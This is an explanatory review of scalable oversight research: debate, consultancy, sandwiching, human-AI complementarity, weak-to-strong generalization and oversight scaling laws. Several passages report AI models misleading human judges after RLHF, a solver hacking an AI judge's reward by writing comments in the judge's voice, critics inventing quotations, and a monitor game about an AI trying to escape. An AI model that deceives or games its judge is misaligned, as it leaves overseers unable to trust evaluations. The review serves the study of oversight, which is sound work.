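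*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* points out that developers need a way to measure accuracy to find the peak and stop optimising there, but they don't have one for the tasks where they most need a judge.

Marklund and colleagues extend the worry to far more capable systems. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless the goal contains an impractical amount of information about what people want. A weaker agent with the same goal can still do some good, a pattern they call Goldilocks' Law. The proof assumes that the agent can infer nothing about the value of most outcomes from the value of one. Human preferences have much more structure than that, since anyone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next, so the result gives more reason for caution than for expecting a catastrophe.

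### Checking and producing

The main reply is that checking an answer is often easier than producing it. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by giving its factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Finding them reportedly took him "three years of Sundays". Anyone can check them in a few minutes by multiplying them, without knowing how he found them or whether he was honest.

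The check also stays reliable under any amount of optimisation. A system could search through a trillion wrong pairs of factors and never find one that passes, because the multiplication has no rare errors to exploit (in the model's terms, the error has no tail).

Formal proofs come close to this. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After years of work, the referees said they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales and his collaborators then rewrote it so that a computer could check every step, and finished in 2014. A person still has to read the formal statement and confirm that it means what everyone thinks it means, but that is much easier than refereeing the proof. Demski hadn't yet done this for Claude's proofs.

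The reply that checking an answer is easier than producing one is weaker than it looks, because it usually compares checking with producing a good answer. An overseer has to worry about how hard it is to produce a bad answer that passes the check. This is impossible with the factors of a number, which can be checked by multiplying them, but it can be easy with computer code. The Heartbleed bug, a simple programming mistake, remained for two years in software that secured much of the internet, even though anyone could read the code and nobody had tried to hide the bug.

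Long-run effects are hard to check because the evidence arrives slowly. Suppose a change to the grid raises the yearly chance of a major blackout from 1% to 3%. The chance of going ten years without one would be 90% at the old risk and 74% at the new one, so the overseer would learn very little from a decade without a major blackout.

Judging research poses a similar problem. It may take years to learn whether a line of work was worth pursuing, and experts disagree in the meantime. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees review the same 166 papers. Each committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted.

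When people judge an AI system on questions of value, there may be nothing to check their judgement against except their own opinion, and the system may change that opinion. Großmann calls this a "performative target shift", in which AI systems influence the values by which people later judge them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm that alters its user's preferences. They found that even in this very simple simulation, optimising the measure too far could harm the goal.

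Checking a single answer is also much easier than checking the system that wrote it. Großmann cites proofs that deciding whether a neural network has a given property on every possible input can be computationally intractable. These are worst-case results, so particular systems may be easier to check. But someone who has verified a thousand of a system's factorisations has learned almost nothing about how it would run a power grid.

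### When a weaker judge is enough

A much weaker judge is enough when no wrong answer can pass the check. If a few can, the judge may still be good enough, provided that the AI hasn't searched through too many answers. The 3/n rule gives a rough limit. If a judge has decided n test cases without a mistake, and a system then submits the judge's favourite of N answers, the pool may contain up to 3N/n answers, on average, that would fool the judge. Keeping that number below 0.1 requires 30N faultless decisions, which is 300 for a pool of ten and 30,000 for a pool of 1,000. This assumes that the test cases resemble the answers in the pool. A system trained on the judge's approval has in effect searched through many more answers, and those it submits may no longer resemble the test cases.

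Collecting new human judgements during training helps correct the reward model's errors. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, with new comparisons before each, would add βd log k to the final gold score. This doesn't correct the raters' own errors, which new ratings will repeat.

A judge who can't check an AI's answer can sometimes try it out. This is reasonable if the results appear quickly, the judge can measure them without the AI's help, and a failure is easy to reverse. A judge could test a new timetable for one bus route this way, but not a change to the safety thresholds of a national grid.

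The overseer can also insist on answers that are easy to check. The panel deciding about the reservoir could refuse any plan that depends on a flood model nobody can follow, and ask instead for a simple rule, such as never filling the reservoir above 80% before May. The hydrologists could work out what the rule would have done in every spring on record. The AI's best plan might have saved more water, and the panel would never know how much more. The simple rule also wouldn't make it any easier for the panel to decide how much flood risk a good harvest is worth.

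## Experiments with people as judges

Experiments on human judges need questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judges don't. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed using an AI that knows more about the subject than one group of people and less than another. The first group uses the oversight method being tested to try to get correct answers from the AI, and the second group marks the results. The design became known as sandwiching because the AI's knowledge falls between that of the two groups.

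Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran a simple version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants chatted with a language model that was often wrong while answering exam questions and questions about long stories that they had little time to read. With its help they scored roughly ten percentage points higher than the model alone and also beat their own unaided scores, though the model wasn't trying to mislead them.

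Later experiments had some debaters try to convince the judge of a wrong answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Julian Michael and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer that is wrong half the time. The debaters and consultants were people who had read a story hidden from the judge. Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy.

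Persuasive answers misled people when no opponent argued back. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) trained models to win human approval on questions about stories and on programming problems, then gave people three to ten minutes to check each answer. The training didn't make the models better at the tasks, but the share of their wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the stories and 18 for the programs. The two findings are compatible because an opponent in a debate gains by exposing a convincing falsehood, whereas RLHF rewards a lone model for producing one.

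### What a debate adds

Unlike judges who haven't read the story they are asked about, real overseers often start with an opinion. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges had to say whether claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical ones. They gave a first answer, then questioned either two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o arguing for opposite answers (a debate) or one copy arguing for an answer chosen at random (a consultancy). Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy.

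The small change after consultancy is the net result of many judges switching answers in both directions. Judges who had been wrong switched to the right answer 75% of the time when the consultant argued for it, and judges who had been right switched to the wrong answer 51% of the time when the consultant argued for that. So consultants were more persuasive when they were right, even with no opponent to challenge them, but not by enough to make listening to them worthwhile. Judges with mainstream views went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Sceptics also did slightly better with debate, though that difference could be due to chance.

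Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people on subjects that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. Each participant first chose between two general statements, for instance about whether anyone has built an aircraft that reliably flies faster than sound. The experimenters used these answers to form groups in which about half the people began with a false belief. The participant then chose between two more specific claims. In the aircraft example, one claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market. The other was that it funded early research and gave up because the idea wasn't viable. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated the claims for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn, and the participant chose again.

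The main result comes from a debate experiment with 92 people. Before the debate, 38 of them (41.3%) were right, and afterwards 53 were (57.6%). Nineteen people switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. In the consultancy experiment, where 80 people heard only one side, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 away from it, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Yet confidence rose more in the consultancy group, from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, than in the debate group, where it rose from 58 to 68.

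This is good evidence that debate corrects mistakes, but much weaker evidence that it makes people reliable, because 92 people tossing coins would score at least 57.6% about one time in eleven. The final scores for debate and consultancy are nine points apart, which could easily happen by chance in groups of this size. The debate group also started lower and had more room to improve. Among people who began with the false general belief, debate raised accuracy from 20% to 44%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

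In another of the experiments, participants read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related one. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% beforehand. They may have learned something general from the debate, but the result is also consistent with their having learned nothing.

After the experiments, Carro and colleagues also calculated how juries would have done by grouping people who had read the same debate into 72 juries of three. With each vote weighted by the person's stated confidence, the juries were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. With equally weighted votes, the figures were 43.1% and 62.5%. Condorcet's theorem predicts an advantage of about this size, since a majority of three independent judges is right 62% of the time if each judge is right 58% of the time.

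The 65.3% also depends on who sits on the juries. In half of the 72 groups, most members had started with the true general belief, and those groups reached 86.1%. The other half reached 44.4%. If four juries in five had a mistaken majority, as they might on a subject most people get wrong, the same figures would give an average of about 53%.

Discussing the case in small groups after a debate didn't make people more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it, though their confidence went up. Confidence stated straight after a debate did somewhat predict accuracy. In a pooled sample where 61% of all judgements were right, 74% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 were right. A developer could keep only the confident verdicts, but would then have no human verdict on the other cases.

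The same study also had AI models judge the debates, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the larger models probably knew many of the answers already. All five larger models were more accurate before reading anything than people were after a debate, so a developer who only wanted to know which claim was true would have done better to ask one of those models. The reason to ask people instead has to be that models might share the debaters' mistakes or aims.

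### Winning by rhetoric

Nobody had trained the debaters in these two studies to exploit a judge. Liu and colleagues had language models debate four short detective mysteries, with one side accusing the culprit and the other accusing the innocent suspect whom readers had most often blamed. In some debates, the researchers deliberately helped one side by having it anchor the judge on an early claim, use fallacies, add needless jargon or pad its argument. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the real culprit.

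The 8.6-point shift towards the manipulated side had a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. With a shift of that size, a side that would otherwise win half of its debates would win about 59% if it used one of these techniques. The estimates for individual techniques range from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for padding, but each is based on a fraction of the participants and none was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show which technique works best.

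The 8.6 points also reflect rhetorical tricks that had been selected for their effect on AI models. Liu and colleagues first showed every manipulated debate to six models. They kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. The study is therefore a poor guide to ordinary rhetoric, but perhaps a better guide to a debater trained to win. A debater trained on human verdicts could find tricks that work better on people than these did.

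However, the experimenters rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches and reused the other side's speeches from the ordinary debate. Opponents therefore couldn't point out the fallacies their rivals had just committed, which debate relies on them to do. The experiment shows that people are susceptible to these techniques when nobody points them out, but how much of the effect would survive a good reply is unknown.

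Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Each mystery kept the same order throughout, so these figures compare two mysteries with two others. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but the first two mysteries may have been easier.

Warning people about tricks might help, though the evidence is limited. The 88 people who correctly identified which side had used a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they were asked about the trick only after giving their verdict, and people may be quicker to notice tricks in an argument they have already rejected.

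Current AI systems can be very persuasive without special tricks. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than laypeople, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. This held even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and stood to win £1,000. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

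The AI's advantage seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly. When the experimenters made it write at human speed and length, experts could match it after coaching. This suggests that limiting how much an AI can write, and how fast, would be a simple safeguard. Carro and colleagues' limit of 100 words per turn may already have provided some of this protection. But a word limit also reduces the true information a judge receives, and some honest arguments need more than 100 words.

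Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations and changes of opinion, which aren't right or wrong in the way that answers to factual questions are, so their results don't show that AI can persuade people of falsehoods as easily as truths. The results are a reason not to rely on experience to protect an overseer who hears from only one AI, because experienced persuaders were less persuasive than the AI even in their own line of work. In a debate between AIs, both sides have the same advantage, so much of it may cancel out.

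### When people and AI make different mistakes

An overseer who is less accurate than the AI can still be useful by being right where the AI is wrong. If the two together judge better than either does alone, they have complementarity. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measure how much of it is available with two quantities:

opportunity: Ω = P(people right and AI wrong)

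risk: R = P(people wrong and AI right)

The opportunity is the share of questions on which listening to people would correct the AI. The risk is the share on which it would spoil a correct answer. If somebody always chose the right source whenever there was one, the accuracy would be

P(AI right) + Ω.

This beats the better of the two sources by whichever of Ω and R is smaller.

Shi and colleagues collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Some questions asked about facts or local customs, some asked whether an AI model was lying, and others asked whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. At least three people answered each question, and their most common answer was right 62.5% of the time. A version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. Only the people were right on 12.7% of questions (the opportunity), and only Claude was right on 15.5% (the risk). Always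 choosing the right source would therefore have given an accuracy of 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%.

People and AI scored nearly the same partly because Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which a test model scored below 70%. The 78.0% is an upper limit that nobody could expect to reach, since some of the opportunity is luck. On yes-or-no questions, a person who tossed a coin would be right on half of the AI's mistakes. With an AI that is 65.3% accurate, coin tosses would give an opportunity of about 17%, higher than the 12.7% for real people, and no method could tell the lucky tosses from the unlucky ones. Not all the questions were yes-or-no, so it is hard to say how much of the 12.7% reflects knowledge.

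In practice, Shi and colleagues captured almost none of it. They tried many rules for deciding when to take the human answer, mostly based on how confident each source was. Even when they picked the best rule afterwards for each of 260 set-ups, the combined answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better single source.

They also gave people help from an AI, using two methods adapted from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dern and colleagues, 2026). In one, Claude Sonnet suggested up to three possible answers, each with a short reason. In the other, Google's Gemini split the task into parts, filled in the parts where its confidence was high and left the rest to the person. The table shows people's accuracy separately for questions the same model got right and questions it got wrong when answering alone.

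| | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, compared with Sonnet | 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| With three possible answers from Sonnet | 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| Unaided, compared with Gemini | 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| With parts filled in by Gemini | 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

The help took away much of people's ability to correct the AI, although it made little difference to the figures in the last column. With the three possible answers, the opportunity fell from 12.7% to about 7%, and the best accuracy possible from combining the two sources fell from 78% to about 72%. On one set of dangerous plans, unaided people recognised the danger 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for people given the two kinds of help.

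Seeing alternatives did little to prevent this. When Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right, people seldom picked the right one. On a test about lying models, they picked it 11% of the time, even though the list was in random order and didn't mark the favourite. Gemini's method was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on the questions about local customs it filled in 96% of the parts itself.

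Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the decline. On two of the eight sets of questions, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping people, so the models' advice may have been worse than the table indicates. Still, accuracy on the AI's mistakes fell by about 15 points with both methods, and an earlier experiment found a similar problem.

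### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had people and an AI fact-checker rate 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote among them, so people seemed to have little to add.

Jain and colleagues ran the AI about 50 times on each sentence and measured how often its verdicts agreed. On the 280 sentences where agreement was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct verdicts. They chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

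Different groups of raters then got different amounts of help on the sentences where the AI was unsure. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much better when the verdict was right and much worse when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. The only help that clearly improved accuracy was a list of search results and quotations from web pages, without the AI's opinion of them. Raters with this evidence scored 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, compared with 71.3% unaided. They weren't misled where the verdict was wrong, scoring 64.0% compared with 61.5% unaided.

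Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when raters with access to evidence handled the doubtful sentences. Practice may account for some of this, because many of the raters had taken part in an earlier round. In a later round, with more practised raters, the combined accuracy was 90.3% when people worked alone. The evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone.

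One group saw the AI's case for each side, a kind of one-round debate. They did neither better nor worse than unaided raters, and Jain and colleagues wonder whether people ignored the arguments. The result may differ from those of the other debate studies because Jain's raters could search the web, whereas Carro and colleagues told participants not to look anything up and the early experiments hid the story from judges. The results suggest that debate gives a judge information and a reason to doubt it, and that a judge who can find the information elsewhere gains less. The debate in Jain's study was also very short, and neither side could answer the other.

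The comparison with consultancy can also mislead here. A consultant is wrong half the time, so a person who always agreed with one would score 50%, while always agreeing with Jain's fact-checker would score 87.7%, better than nearly anyone could do by thinking independently. Experiments that show debate beating consultancy therefore don't show that it beats an ordinary AI assistant that tries to be right. They are more relevant when an AI may be trying to mislead and the judge can't tell in advance whether it is safe to defer to it.

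Both kinds of experiment indicate that an overseer should be careful about when the AI's conclusion appears. Shi and colleagues suggest recording people's own judgement before they see the AI's advice. A developer could then count how many of the cases the AI gets wrong people judge correctly before and after seeing its advice, instead of measuring only overall accuracy.

### Judges who face a much stronger AI

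Sandwiching limits the gap between the judge and the AI, because somebody has to know the answers. Carro and colleagues' judges didn't know about supersonic flight, but an encyclopaedia would have covered it. In the experiments with hidden stories, the debaters' main advantage was having read the text. Khan and colleagues let them use quotations that the judge knew were genuine, so a single line from the story could close much of the gap. A person overseeing a superhuman AI engineer might have no comparable piece of evidence to look for.

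As an AI improves, a person's disagreement with it also becomes weaker evidence that it is wrong. In Shi and colleagues' data, when either the people or the AI was right but not both, the people were right about 45% of the time, so their objections were well worth considering. Suppose instead the AI is right on 99% of yes-or-no questions, and people catch half of its mistakes but wrongly reject 20% of its correct answers. In 1,000 questions, they will object about 203 times and be right five times. An overseer who starts deferring to the AI after being wrong so often isn't lazy, but will let through the five mistakes they would have caught. Choosing cases on which the AI is unsure, as Jain and colleagues did, would help only if the AI is unsure about its mistakes.

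In most of these experiments, the AI also hadn't been trained against its judges. Khan and colleagues selected persuasive arguments and Liu and colleagues selected effective tricks, but only Wen and colleagues measured how people were affected by a model that had been rewarded in training for winning approval. Carro and colleagues' debaters argued for fixed statements, so they couldn't choose claims that people misjudge.

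Chess might allow a fairer test. Engines have been far stronger than the best human players for about two decades, and playing a position out usually shows whose advice was sound. An experimenter could ask an amateur to choose between two advisers who both use engines, one of them dishonest, and test whether better explanations or more time improved the choice. Unlike people overseeing a plan for a reservoir, the amateur would not have to decide what counts as success.

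## Experiments with weaker AI models as judges

Tests with people are slow and expensive, and researchers can't adjust a person's ability. Many researchers therefore use a weaker AI model as the judge instead. They can choose a smaller or larger model to see how the gap in ability affects the results. As in the tests with people, they know the right answers and can count the judge's mistakes. A model can also judge every answer in a training run, rather than the small sample that people could judge.

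### Students that outperform their supervisors

Much of this work goes back to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), in which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI asked what a strong model learns from a weak model's labels. Their method compares three models:

1. The experimenters train a small model on correct answers to some task. This is the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labels new questions, making some mistakes, and a large model trains on those labels. This is the student.
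3. A second copy of the large model trains on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, the best the student could hope for.

The result is a single number:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 50%. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, points out that a student that copied its supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes, would have recovered 0%.

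Students usually do better than that because a large model has already learned much of what the task requires, and the labels mainly show it which task to do. GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Burns and colleagues had to add a training term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions to get this result. Students trained only on the weak labels fell far short of the ceiling, which suggested to them that methods like RLHF may scale poorly to superhuman models.

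Later work has mostly tried to choose which weak labels to use. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024), a student trained on all of a small Llama 2 model's solutions to reasoning problems scored 42.4%. Training on a selected subset raised this to 53.7%, close to the 54.2% achieved by using an answer key to keep only the solutions with correct final answers. With a better supervisor, the improvement from selection shrank from 11.3 points to 4.6. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also drops the supervisor's labels where the student seems able to answer without them.

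*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) helps explain where the gains come from. It argues that a student that is right 60% of the time can learn from a supervisor that is right 70% of the time and end up at 75% because the two know different things. If their mistakes are independent, at least one of them is right on 88% of the questions. If the student knows only what the supervisor also knows, that figure falls to 70% because the student has nothing to add. The paper also finds that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve, which is bad for this kind of oversight.

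This method lets an overseer of superhuman AI use a supervisor that is wrong quite often, but the overseer must then trust the student to depart from the supervisor's labels where they are wrong. Nobody can calculate the performance gap recovered without the correct answers.

### How the odds change with the gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimate how quickly oversight gets harder as the model being overseen gets stronger. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. The games were a party game about finding a hidden traitor, a debate before a judge, a test in which one model hid a flaw in a computer program and the other looked for it, and a role-play in which a monitor tried to stop an AI from escaping.

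They measured skill with Elo ratings, as in chess. A player who is d points weaker wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)),

which is 24% for a gap of 200 points, 9% for 400 and 1% for 800. This applies to ratings within a game. To compare games, Engels and colleagues rated each model's general ability by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, and fitted lines showing how general ability translates into skill at each game.

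When the opponent was 400 points ahead in general ability, the overseer's estimated chance of success was 51.7% in the debate, 13.5% in the traitor game, 10.0% in the programming game and 9.4% in the role-play. The chances fall further as the gap grows. The debate figure is far higher than the others but barely above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin, so at a 400-point gap the judge had learned almost nothing.

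The fitted lines give more reason for optimism about debate than that figure does. Accuracy rose with the judge's ability, and more capable debaters were no better at misleading judges. In the programming game, extra ability helped the attacker more than the overseer because stronger attackers more often produced a flawed program that worked as intended, though their flaws were no harder to spot. So the rules of the contest can matter as much as the gap in ability.

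Engels and colleagues also analyse a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose the rules give the overseer a 400-point advantage, so that it beats an equally able opponent 91% of the time. Suppose also that each point of general ability adds one point of skill in the game, and that the final system is 800 points stronger than the first overseer. Overseeing the final system directly succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps of 400 points, each step succeeds 50% of the time, so both succeed 25% of the time. Four steps of 200 points succeed 33% of the time, the best result for any number of steps. If the rules favour neither side, adding steps lowers the chance of success.

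The calculation treats the steps as independent and makes the strong assumption that a model becomes a trustworthy overseer once it has lost its own contest. The success rates for the four games come from the fitted lines and use the best number of steps for each game. The opponents were ordinary models instructed to deceive, and a model that plays an escaping AI in a story may be bad at actually escaping.

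### When a critic helps a weak judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested whether debate helps a weak model decide if a stronger model's answer is correct. Earlier experiments often hid a text from the judge, but in this one the judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, so any benefit had to come from better checking. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark.

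In the debate, one copy of the stronger model proposed a solution and another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. In the consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. Neither setup required a model to argue for an answer it judged wrong, which makes this consultancy a harder baseline for debate to beat than one in which the consultant is wrong half the time.

The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. If 70% of the answers are right, a judge that approves every answer has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%.

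| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change with debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

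Debate clearly helped in the first three pairs and made no measurable difference in the other two. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the third pair was 7.3 points. Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting wrong answers they would otherwise have approved. This is the more useful correction if the verdicts will be used to train a model, because approving a wrong answer rewards the reasoning behind it.

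Elasky and colleagues think that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. Both conditions held in the first three pairs and failed in the other two. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of cases. With a critic, it did so in only 16–31% and summarised the critic's opinion instead, rather like the people who stopped correcting the AI once they had seen its suggestions. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and because the two conditions held or failed together in every pair, the experiment can't show which matters more.

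Debate helps only judges above some threshold of capability, according to Elasky and colleagues in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post they rewrote in June. That threshold can't be the ability to solve the problem alone, since Gemini 3 Flash gained 14 points from debate on puzzles when it could solve only one in eight of them by itself.

Removing the rebuttals from the debates made no measurable difference, so a single critique supplied nearly all the benefit. Where debate helped, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's own, so a developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdict directly. These critics were not rewarded for misleading anyone, and if they had been, a judge who adopted the critic's view would have been much less useful.

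### Training against a weak judge

Training can reward models for winning debates. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first case in which training debaters made their judge more accurate, using questions about stories the judge couldn't see. The 2026 experiments address the more practical question of whether training against a weak judge produces a model that gives better answers.

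In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting errors in how it is given. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems. It voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same Flash model also played a critic, which was rewarded with the share of votes against the solver.

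Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. The solver had learned to write comments in its solutions as if it were the judge or a critic, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's votes alone and training on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues call this share the performance gap recovered, but Burns and colleagues measured the gap from the supervisor's own score. If the gap is measured that way, from the judge's 66.7%, training without a critic recovers about 56% of it and debate about 76%.

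A two-point gain in accuracy is small, and the evidence for it is three training runs without a critic and four with one. Preventing the later decline matters more, because developers often can't tell when to stop training.

The critic could also exploit the judge's bias toward longer critiques. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this. The early runs led Kenton and colleagues to see judge hacking as the probable default without such restrictions.

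Their other experiments suggest why a weak judge is so easy to exploit:

- Rewarded for classifying solutions correctly, the critic learned to do so reasonably well. Rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. Being able to recognise the truth did not make it persuasive.
- When they cut the training data to a fifth, mathematical skill carried over to new problems less well, but skill at pleasing the judge suffered much less. A trick that works on one problem may well work on the next, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics.
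- Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions, as raters do in RLHF, led to faster hacking than asking about one solution at a time.

They also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. The critic then began inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. When the solver could reply, accuracy returned almost to the level reached with the normal judge. So rebuttals can help in training, at least with a very weak judge, even though they did not help when Elasky and colleagues only collected verdicts.

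Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time, with less encouraging results. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The solver could still improve because training favors the solutions that receive more reward. If a judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, it wrongly rejects 80% of correct work, but a correct solution still receives four times as much reward on average as a wrong one. The solver can learn from such a judge, though nobody should rely on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues point out that the solver could already do most of the problems, which they think is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning.

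It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by sampling many solutions and selecting those that did best with the judge, on 28 problems in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles. On the programming problems, stronger selection made solutions more likely to persuade the judge but less likely to be correct. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, but also selecting the critic's best arguments made no measurable difference. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, by contrast, a fixed critic did no better than no critic. A likely explanation is that selection finds only tricks the solver already uses occasionally, while long training develops new ones that a fixed critic can't keep up with.

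### Letting experts rule answers out

Critics in these experiments helped most by getting wrong answers rejected, and people can sometimes do that without knowing the right answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers questions that cross several fields, so that no single expert can answer them. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't heart disease.

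Suppose each question has K possible answers, each belonging to a different expert's field. For every question, the developer picks one of the fields at random and asks its expert whether the answer lies there. A yes gives the correct answer. A no rules out one option. If q is the share of these partial labels on which the AI avoids the ruled-out option, its accuracy is

(K − 1)q − (K − 2).

For example, suppose there are four options (K = 4) and the AI is right 70% of the time. When it is wrong, there is a one in three chance that the expert ruled out the option it chose. The expert therefore rules out the AI's answer on 10% of all questions, so q is 90%, and the formula gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. Partial labels contain less information than full ones, so matching the precision of 100 full labels would take about 386 partial labels here, and about 1,240 if there were ten options.

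Developers can also use the labels to train an AI system, by ranking candidate designs. Yin and colleagues use a program that searches through designs for an AI agent, such as different sequences of prompts and model calls. The program estimates each design's accuracy from the partial labels and uses the estimates to choose which designs to develop further. This improves the system without changing the model inside it. Developers can also apply the same correction to the penalties used in ordinary training of a classifier, so that partial labels change the classifier, on average, in the same direction as full labels would.

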